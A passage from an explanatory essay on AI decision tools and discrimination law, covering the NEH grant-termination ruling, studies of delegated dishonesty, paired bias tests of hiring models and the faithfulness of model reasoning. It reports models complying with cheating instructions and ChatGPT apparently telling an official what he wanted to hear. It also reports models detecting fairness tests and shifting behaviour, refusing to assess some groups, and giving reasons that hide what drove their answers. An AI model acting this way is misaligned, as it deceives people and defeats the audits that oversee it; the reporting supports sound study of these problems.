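| Edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | Yes | Adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| History of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | Yes | The industry influenced officials |

McMahon mocks several of these answers, and few people would defend the one about plastics. But nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT was wrong, because Fox gave no definition to check the answers against. The words "relate at all" are so broad that almost any project about history or culture might qualify. By contrast, a lawyer could compare Colorado's faulty benefit rules with the statute they were supposed to carry out.

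The model did not reliably follow even the precise parts of the prompt. Its answer about plastics is roughly 175 characters long, well over the 120-character limit. The answer also begins its explanation with "This description", a phrase that, according to ACLS's list, the prompt prohibited. McMahon quotes the prompt without that prohibition, so Fox may have used more than one version, but both sources include the length limit. A line of code that cut answers off at 120 characters would have enforced that limit every time.

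### What the record let the court establish

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale". The plaintiffs therefore had written reasons from before the terminations, which the woman suing the real-estate company lacks, and could compare them with the reasons the government gave the grantees. One version of the form letter told recipients that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms and no longer served the agency's priorities. DOGE had not checked whether any recipients had broken the terms, and the letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

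On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful because they punished projects for the views they seemed to express, they discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits, and DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. The prompt mattered most to the finding of discrimination. The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits, and the prompt mentions none. But McMahon found hundreds of answers whose explanation rested solely on a project's connection with a particular race, gender or other such trait. The keyword list, unlike the prompt, named several such groups. Fox also agreed under oath that the Colfax documentary was DEI, because "It's focused on a singular race."

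The common process also allowed the grantees to sue together. The government argued that the court would have to examine whether each grant really involved DEI. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy didn't matter, since any grant that received it was marked for termination. She contrasted this with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, where local managers had each used their own discretion.

The plaintiffs alleged that DOGE had used AI searches focused on race, sex and immigration status to decide which grants to cancel. The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any classifying by viewpoint, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with the model. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that an agency that adopts a model's classifications is responsible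 for them. She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the AI that wrote it.

The plaintiffs needed emails and testimony to show who had made the final decisions. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he emailed Fox that grants should continue where the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The rationales had helped McDonald spot bad decisions, but in practice he had no power to correct them.

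### What it left unexplained about single grants

The explanation a grantee reads in the spreadsheet may not be why ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the project. The prompt made ChatGPT give its answer first, so it wrote each explanation to fit an answer it had already given.

The grantee also can't tell whether a "No" would have saved the project. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label and more than 300 did not. McMahon found that DOGE had targeted the unlabelled grants because the previous administration had awarded them. She concluded that it cancelled the labelled ones because of the label alone, which is a fair account of how DOGE justified those cancellations. But if DOGE was willing to cancel nearly everything, it might have cancelled many of them anyway.

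The surviving grants are no easier to explain. Most were archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, but one paid for 200 new entries in an online encyclopedia of Virginia. McDonald said under oath that he had no idea why that grant survived when DOGE had terminated others for promoting inclusiveness.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is plausible, but she cites no test of it. An expert could give the model the same descriptions with a neutral question, each in a new conversation, and count how many answers changed. But this would require the version Fox used in March 2025, which McMahon identifies only as ChatGPT.

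### Eleven months to see the prompt

ACLS and two other scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grantees followed. The government first produced 27 documents, which it told the court were the complete record. None showed DOGE's role, the keyword search or the use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) notes that McMahon still blocked the terminations provisionally in July 2025. At that point she thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted beyond its powers.

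In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald in late January 2026, and ACLS released the exhibits on 6 March, eleven months after the termination letters. With this evidence, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on the question of DOGE's powers. Mobley's lawyers have waited far longer for Workday's records, but Workday is a private company, while a federal agency generally has to show a court the materials behind the decision under review.

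Some evidence never reached the court because officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion switched on. McMahon criticised this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

The ruling cancels the termination letters and permanently bars the government from enforcing them, but it doesn't order the government to pay anyone. To force payment, grantees may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims. In its statement on the ruling, ACLS (2026) mentions one appeal, the plaintiffs' own, over the closing of NEH offices and programmes. The appeals court was to hear it on 29 May 2026. The government had 60 days to appeal against the ruling on the grants.

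### Delegating by rule, by example or by goal

Fox's keyword list showed which groups he was looking for, but his prompt contained only the abbreviation DEI. Someone who wants a dishonest or unlawful result may prefer the vaguer kind of instruction. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of an instruction affects what people ask a machine to do.

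In their first study, 597 Americans saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so a reported six paid six cents. The rolls added up to 35, but anyone who reported ten sixes would get 60 cents. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of reporting:

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest, approximately |
|---|---|---|
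| Themselves | Enter each result | 95% |
| By rule | State which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| By example | Choose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine on: honest, partly false or all sixes | 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, about 600 could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half of those 600 delegated, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

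To cheat by rule, a participant has to tell the machine in writing to report a six when the die shows a one. Anyone who later finds that instruction can see the lie in it. A participant who turns the dial towards profit has only expressed a wish for more money. The program then sets a target between 35 and 60, picks rolls at random and changes them until the total matches. The participant can believe, or tell an investigator, that they never asked for a false report. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. They measured what people requested, not what an investigator could later prove, but such a vague request should also make intent harder to prove.

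The figure of 15 percent probably overstates the effect. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. Someone who chose the middle position to avoid thinking about the choice counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead, and when they relabelled the dial.

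In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. They described about a quarter of these instructions as asking for cheating, much the same as in the rule condition. So writing in plain language did not by itself make people more dishonest, perhaps because most of them still spelled out what they wanted. But independent readers judged that 40 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Even when an instruction is stored word for word, people can disagree about what its writer intended.

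The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an instruction asked for outright cheating, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the others 98 percent. About half the people refused and reported honestly, although they earned less. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60 percent of the time, still more often than people did. Warnings reduced the models' cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about honesty had much less effect on the three newer models. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

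A person who refuses a dishonest instruction is a check on whoever gave it, and may later be a witness. McDonald could not save the grants, but his email became some of the strongest evidence in the case. ChatGPT answered Fox's question without objecting. Köbis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could partly offset the loss of a person who might refuse or become a witness.

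### Prompts compared with code and with discretion

In the NEH case, Fox used a coded rule, a prompt and his own judgment on the same body of grants. Anyone with the descriptions and the keyword list can repeat his search, get the same matches and see that "gay" was one of the terms. With the prompt, an outsider can read the question and every answer, but would have to guess what ChatGPT counted as DEI and might get different answers on a second run. Fox's own judgment is the hardest to examine because no one can re-run it. He admitted that the label "Craziest Grants" reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

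This supports the view that a prompt leaves better evidence than human discretion and worse evidence than code. But much of the evidence missing from the prompt came from Fox's testimony, in which he admitted that he had never defined DEI. If he had been more guarded, or if the model had assessed the grants with nobody reading its answers, the plaintiffs would have had a list of the model's odd explanations and less proof of what anyone intended.

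How a plain-language instruction compares with code also depends on the kind of code. The criterion is visible in a keyword list or a points table, but not in a model fitted to examples. In the die-roll study, people who delegated by example cheated about twice as often as those who wrote rules. An employer who trains a screener on carefully chosen past hires may leave less evidence of intent than one who writes an explicit prompt. Prompts also vary in how clearly they define their terms. If Fox had included a definition of DEI, lawyers could have compared each answer with that definition.

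An expert could also use a stored prompt to run an experiment that the court did not need. McMahon compared the two veterans' projects and concluded that ethnicity explained the different answers. But the projects also differed in content, since one offered talks honouring veterans' service and the other a reading programme. The expert could remove only the words "Chinese American" from the first description and submit both versions many times. If the "Yes" usually became a "No", those two words would be the reason, even if ChatGPT gave a different explanation.

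## Testing language models for discrimination with paired applications

In a paired test, an expert gives a system two versions of a case that differ in one trait and compares the decisions. Removing the words "Chinese American" from a grant description and resubmitting it is one example. The woman the real-estate company rejected could use the same method. Suppose a court orders the company to hand over its prompt, the model version it used and 1,000 past applications. Her expert makes two copies of each application, identical except that one has a man's name and pronouns and the other has a woman's. The expert submits every copy in a new conversation and records whether the model rates it highly enough for an interview.

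### Counting the flips

Most applications will get the same answer under both names, and those pairs reveal nothing about the effect of sex. The evidence is in the flips, the pairs in which the two copies get different answers. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the man's copy gets an interview and *c* the number in which only the woman's does. With *n* pairs, the effect of changing the name is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If sex made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the standard deviation of *b* − *c* would be √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test divides the difference by that amount:

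*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

Chance alone gives a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the expert tests 1,000 applications and finds 80 flips in favour of the man's copy and 45 in favour of the woman's. The effect is 35/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points, and *z* is 35/√125, or about 3.1. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. With only 200 applications and the same rates, she would find 16 flips one way and 9 the other. The effect would still be 3.5 points, but *z* would be 7/√25 = 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

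Using the same résumé twice also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of applications. If the model interviewed 24 percent of applicants, using 1,000 résumés for the men and a different 1,000 for the women would give a standard error of 1.9 points under the formula for the résumé audits. The expert could not have distinguished a 3.5-point gap from chance. With paired copies, the standard error is 1.1 points.

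Researchers can easily test a model on many paired applications because it answers in seconds and, in a new conversation, has no memory of the first copy. Real employers would notice the duplicate, and they take days or weeks to reply. Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to study 108 firms. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had each of fourteen models judge 48,048 applications just for their test of race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used McNemar's test on 2,500 loan applications and detected a 3.7-point effect from one sentence about the applicant's religion.

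Anyone can run such tests on a model sold to the public. But testing the real-estate company's hiring requires the expert to have the company's own prompt and settings, because those can change the model's answer.

### A bias that changed direction

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, an advantage of 2.12 percentage points for white names. None of the thirteen later models they tested significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, although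 two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

A model that favours Black applicants or women also treats people differently because of race or sex, which Title VII forbids. Even when the gap between groups is small, many individual decisions can change. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, chose only the white applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black applicant in 1,421. That gap is negligible, but the two applicants received different decisions in nearly 12 percent of pairs. McNemar's test doesn't show whether the model was reacting to particular names or would have changed its answer even with the same name.

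In an earlier study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked models to score résumés out of 100. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Compared with white men with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would raise Black women's chances of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

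A tester who looked only at race would have missed most of this, because the advantage for Black women almost cancels the penalty for Black men. If half of each racial group were women, Black applicants would average only about 0.07 points below white applicants.

GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores than men in one study but rejected them more often in the other. The teams may have used different releases, and they set different tasks, with one asking for a score and the other for a yes or no. An employer that relied on either study to decide how to use GPT-3.5 could have been wrong about which sex the model favoured.

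### Twenty-nine models and human employers

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from public data on the skills, schooling and experience the work requires. They wrote eight versions of each candidate's résumé, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not, and stated these traits outright in a block of personal information. They then drew 400 pairs of different candidates per occupation and asked each model to choose one candidate from each pair, for a total of 70,800 choices per model.

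The two candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as in sex, race or disability, so counting flips wouldn't work. Wang and colleagues instead fitted an equation that gives the log odds of choosing candidate *i* over candidate *j*:

log[*P*(*i*)/*P*(*j*)] = Σ_*d* β_*d* Δ*d* + *X*′δ + λΔ*p*.

Each Δ*d* is the difference between the candidates in one trait, such as sex. *X* contains the differences in their qualifications, and Δ*p* records which résumé came first. The coefficient β_*d* is the effect of the trait when everything else is equal. The same equation also estimates the effect of a year of education, so researchers can express the effect of a trait in years of education.

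Twenty of the 29 models were instruction-tuned. The other nine were base models, which have learned only to continue text. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The researchers compared the models with people using a review of 169 résumé audits from several countries.

| Candidate, compared with an otherwise identical one | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
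|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +2.6% | +13% | +4% |
| Black | +1.9% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −6% | −41% |

When a woman and a man are evenly matched, an advantage of 13 percent means that the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100. Another year of education would help her about as much.

The comparison with employers is rougher than it looks in the table. Employers in the audits could call both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Most real applicants also don't state their race on a résumé. The size of the racial penalty among employers depends on which audits one uses, and Wang and colleagues calculate a much smaller one, about 9 percent, from the experiment by Kline and colleagues. With either benchmark, though, the models' preference by race is the opposite of employers'.

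Kline and colleagues found that a minority of employers did much of the discriminating, so an applicant whom one firm turned down unfairly could try another. Wang and colleagues worry that if most firms used models with the same preferences, a disabled applicant would face a small penalty nearly everywhere. Regulators could detect that penalty more easily, though, by testing a few models instead of thousands of managers.

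### What instruction tuning changed

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. They suspected that this came from later training meant to correct bias. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama, Qwen and Olmo, whose developers publish models from both before and after instruction tuning. In ten matched pairs of models, the tuning increased the advantage of women by 396 percent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent and the penalty for disability by 152 percent.

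These percentages can mislead because the base models chose almost at random. They gave little weight to sex or race, but also little to qualifications, and tuning increased the weights on qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to the weight on a year of education, the effects of sex and race changed little. In the matched models, being a woman helped an applicant about as much as 1.2 years of education before tuning and 1.3 after it, and being Black helped about as much as 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Tuning clearly made the models more likely to decide by these traits, which is what matters to the people they reject, but it increased the influence of everything else on the résumé to much the same degree.

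The disability penalty also varied with work experience, from about 7 percent for candidates who had some to 11 percent for those who had none. It was larger in occupations with more disabled workers, and the advantage for women grew with wages. A test that used only experienced applicants for well-paid jobs would underestimate the penalty for a disabled school-leaver.

To find out why tuning had a different effect for disability, the researchers examined Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety portion of its tuning data and checked samples by hand. About 4.6 percent of the examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34 percent less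 often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

Wang and colleagues also switched one candidate's label inside the prompt and measured how much this moved the model's internal numbers towards choosing that candidate. In the last layer of the larger Olmo model, tuning had increased this effect for women and Black candidates and decreased it for disabled candidates. The data and the internal measurements are both consistent with a shortage of examples causing the penalty, but they don't prove it.

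### When realistic details bring bias back

Employers often add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed. The instructions worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. With a short prompt, racial differences in interview rates were close to zero.

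The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, the difference for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed differences of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but the bias returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The bias always favoured Black applicants and women.

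The bias remained about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page. Removing names didn't eliminate it either. When they added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network, some models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to repair the models from the inside. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of its calculation. The researchers recorded the average activations for text about Black people and text about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length 1 along which the model appears to represent race. If *v* is the activation for a new applicant, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far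 it lies along that direction. Let *m* be the midpoint between the two groups. For a single trait, the repair replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*)*u*.

Every applicant now has the midpoint value along that direction, whatever the résumé suggests about race, and the rest of the activation stays the same. In four open models, this change reduced the bias to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked when college affiliations signalled race, though the researchers had found the direction using invented text that signalled race in other ways. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

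A court couldn't order a manager's mind to be repaired this way. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Google can't use it and has to rely on the developer. The experiments covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and they didn't address disability.

### Decisions that change on a second run

Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms suit discrimination law because they are consistent, replicable and flat. They accept that language models choose words partly at random, but say that models "draw from a fixed distribution", so patterns across many applicants remain stable. They cite An and colleagues' study of 361,000 résumés as an example.

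Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured the variation for single applicants by having two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score the same 572 CVs seven times against a fixed list of criteria. Luna's verdict on whether a candidate suited the job differed from its usual verdict on that CV in 5.6 percent of cases, and Sol's in 1.7 percent. The shortlists were much less stable, partly because many candidates had tied scores. On average, a new run dropped 29.6 percent of the candidates in Luna's usual top five and 18.3 percent of those in Sol's.

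Random changes can hide a real bias. If Luna's verdict differs from its usual one 5.6 percent of the time, two runs on the same CV could disagree in up to about 11 percent of cases. Suppose this adds 50 flips in each direction to the expert's 80 and 45. The difference is still 35, but *z* falls from 3.1 to 35/√225, or 2.3, and a somewhat smaller bias would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

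Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on the average scores or ranks that either OpenAI model gave, but they don't conclude that the models are fair. JEV is a "decision model", which assigns probabilities to fixed options without writing any text. Its scores hardly varied between runs, so the study could detect effects of less than half a point out of 100. Luna's scores varied about eight times as much, so the study may have missed effects that small. Another decision model, Laya, gave exactly the same scores every time, so an employer that wants consistent scores can buy a model that gives them.

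A model's "temperature" controls how freely it departs from its most probable words, and some researchers set it to zero to try to remove the randomness. Gao and colleagues did this and described the resulting decisions as deterministic. But *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) both warn that zero temperature does not guarantee the same answer twice. Ul Haq and colleagues tested OpenAI models whose temperature can't be changed when the models reason before answering.

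With enough runs, the expert can average out the randomness, so Kim and Eisler are right about large groups. The randomness is more of a problem for the woman who was rejected. Suppose the expert submits her file 200 times under her own name and 200 times under a man's, and the model recommends an interview 70 times under her name and 96 times under the man's. Her chance of an interview was about 35 percent and would have been about 48 percent under a man's name, a difference that chance can't easily explain. A human interviewer could not supply this kind of evidence. But the company ran her file only once, and nobody can say whether that run would have recommended her under a man's name.

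### Formats, cues and new versions

A replicable test should also produce the same result when another expert repeats it in a slightly different form. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the person's name. They asked the models for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 effects they had planned to test was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place for Black applicants.

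This is good evidence against a large bias under the conditions they tested. But their prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks found bias only after adding a company's details. Wang and colleagues stated race outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran signalled it through applicants' names, and this choice can greatly affect the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of a bias depended on how the researchers indicated the group. *Position* (2026) reports that a simple rule for detecting bias flagged the same model with some sets of prompts but not with others.

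The order of candidates can also matter, but its effect varies between studies. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, candidates listed first ranked about a tenth of a place higher, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of order. Rewording the instruction made no measurable difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's test, so a prompt's exact wording may sometimes matter less than its format and surrounding details.

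Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and then asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time without any hint. The models had also ranked all four candidates as equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt made it obvious that gender was being tested, which is more direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their test by putting the names on applications of varying quality, and then only 2 percent of answers mentioned fairness.

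An employer's test results may go out of date when a vendor replaces the model. Nobody in these studies caught a vendor changing a model without notice, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest how much could change. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. The same score can also mean different things on different models. *Can AI Judge You?* found that the pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A company that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could change who got interviews without anyone deciding to.

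In a lawsuit, then, the "particular employment practice" has to be the model version together with the prompt, the settings and the order of the files. An expert needs all of these, because someone who has only the model's name is testing a different practice. With them, the expert can test the practice far more thoroughly than anyone could test a manager.

Kim and Eisler's third property, flatness, also holds only in part. A language model has one set of weights and no staff with competing interests, but different teams shaped those weights through several kinds of training. Wang and colleagues had to compare models from before and after tuning to separate two of these influences. The prompt adds the employer's own choices, which interact with the training in ways that Karvonen and Marks could not predict.

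### Bias that a direct question misses

Developers train models to avoid prejudiced statements, so asking a model whether it prefers one group is a poor test of whether it discriminates. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that models that looked unbiased when questioned directly still tended to disadvantage marginalised groups when making decisions. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, add that a test overstates fairness if it counts a refusal to answer as a fair answer.

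A model can treat people unequally by refusing to assess some groups more often than others. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip had come from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model had to rate that person's reliability on a scale where 0.5 meant the report was worthless. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, and only the description of the participant changed. In the most extreme case, a model declined to assess Black participants 46 percent of the time and white participants 9 percent of the time. When it declined, it ignored the participant's report. The usual justification for declining was a statement of impartiality.

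When the models did make an assessment, they rated Black participants as slightly more reliable. If the average reliability in those cases were 0.80 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants, a tester who left out the refusals would find a small advantage for Black participants. Counting each refusal as 0.5 would reverse the result, giving 0.54 × 0.80 + 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.66 for Black participants and 0.91 × 0.78 + 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.75 for white participants.

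Warning the models that reports were sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals, but feedback helped. In a twelve-round version, the models learned after each round whether the report had been true, and by the end the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups. Drawing from urns is very different from hiring, but an employer might ask a model how much weight to give a reference, and a tester should count the cases in which it gives no answer. Gao and colleagues excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no", which would matter if a model avoided answering more often for one group.

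### How much of the decomposition survives

Kleinberg and colleagues divided a gap between groups into real differences and the effects of the company's choice of outcome, inputs and training procedure. In a paired test there are no real differences, because both copies of the application describe the same person. But the test measures only the response to the trait the expert changed, so it misses harm done through proxies such as postcodes. Only a comparison of real applicants by group would reveal that harm.

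The expert can still test the company's choice of inputs. The company decides which parts of each application to put in the prompt, so she can remove the college or the postcode, rerun every application and see how much of the gap disappears.

The method fails when the expert tries to test the choice of outcome. She could retrain the earlier screener on two-year sales, but nobody trained the language model to predict any measure of performance at work. She can replace "would fit in with our team" with "would sell the most over two years" and measure the change in the gap, but that changes only the wording of a request. Neither version is based on a measured outcome, so the company would have to check the ratings against later sales, which it has only for the people it hired.

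She can't repeat the training either. Developers of closed models keep the data secret, and few experts could afford the computing power even if they had it. For models published in both forms, the comparison by Wang and colleagues offers a partial substitute:

Δ(tuned) = Δ(base) + [Δ(tuned) − Δ(base)].

The preference for women was 0.126 in log odds. Of this, 0.026 was present before tuning and 0.101, or about four-fifths, appeared during tuning (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). This calculation identifies the stage of training but not the examples responsible. Outsiders can't do it for GPT-5 or Gemini because their base models aren't public.

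Olmo is the exception because its developer has published the tuning data. A researcher could add more examples about disability, tune the base model again and see whether the penalty shrinks, which would test the explanation Wang and colleagues propose. The woman's expert did something similar when she retrained the company's screener.

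## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Paired tests can show the rejected woman how much a man's name would have helped her, but not what else counted against her. The model's written reasoning may be a simpler source. If the real-estate company asked its model to reason before rating each applicant, the company's files contain a paragraph about her, which might attribute her low rating to a lack of sales experience.

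A model's explanation for rejecting an applicant could be sensible and accurate about her file without being the real reason it rejected her. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what drove the decision. Nobody can judge this from the explanation alone, so researchers change something in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether what they changed appears in the model's stated reasoning.

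### Changing the input and checking the reasons

The woman's expert could start by checking what the model's stated reasoning leaves out. If the model usually recommends an interview when the file has a man's name and usually doesn't when it has hers, but sex never appears in the reasoning, then the reasoning has omitted a factor that affected the recommendation.

She could also test the reason the paragraph does cite by adding three years of sales experience to the file. If the model still rejects the application, inexperience was not the deciding factor. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) calls a decision-maker "self-faithful" if changing the condition it names as pivotal also changes the decision. For example, if a model rejects a patient for a clinical trial because the trial accepts only stage IV cancer, it should accept the same patient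 once the cancer reaches stage IV.

Some researchers also look inside the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes altering the evidence in forecasting questions and measuring the change in both the probability the model stated and an estimate read from its internal numbers. A change in the internal estimate can reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Planted cues of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The models' step-by-step explanations justified the wrong answer on its merits and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

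Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests in 2025, but not consistently. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans (2025), in which reasoning models mentioned a cue in 59 percent of cases and other models in 7 percent. One such cue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These rates are a poor guide to hiring, because developers have since replaced the models and because faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, according to earlier work that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews. A professor's recommendation also stands out more in a prompt than an applicant's first name does.

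### A search for factors nobody had listed

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that arise without planted cues. They define an unverbalized bias as a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but that its written reasoning does not cite as a justification. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. To qualify, a factor must flip more decisions in one direction than chance would explain, as measured by McNemar's test, and the reasoning must cite it in no more than 30 percent of all the flips. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

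A tester normally has to suspect a factor before testing it, but Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step:

1. A program sorted the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picked three from each. OpenAI's o3 model read these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might sway a biased reader.
2. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. A third model checked the versions, and the team discarded the 42 percent of proposed factors whose versions differed in other ways too.
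3. The model under test decided on both versions, starting with 200 applications and moving to larger samples. A further model read its reasoning for citations.
4. At each stage, the program dropped factors that the reasoning cited more than 30 percent of the time, as well as those with almost no chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

The search covered seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 résumés for a technology job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

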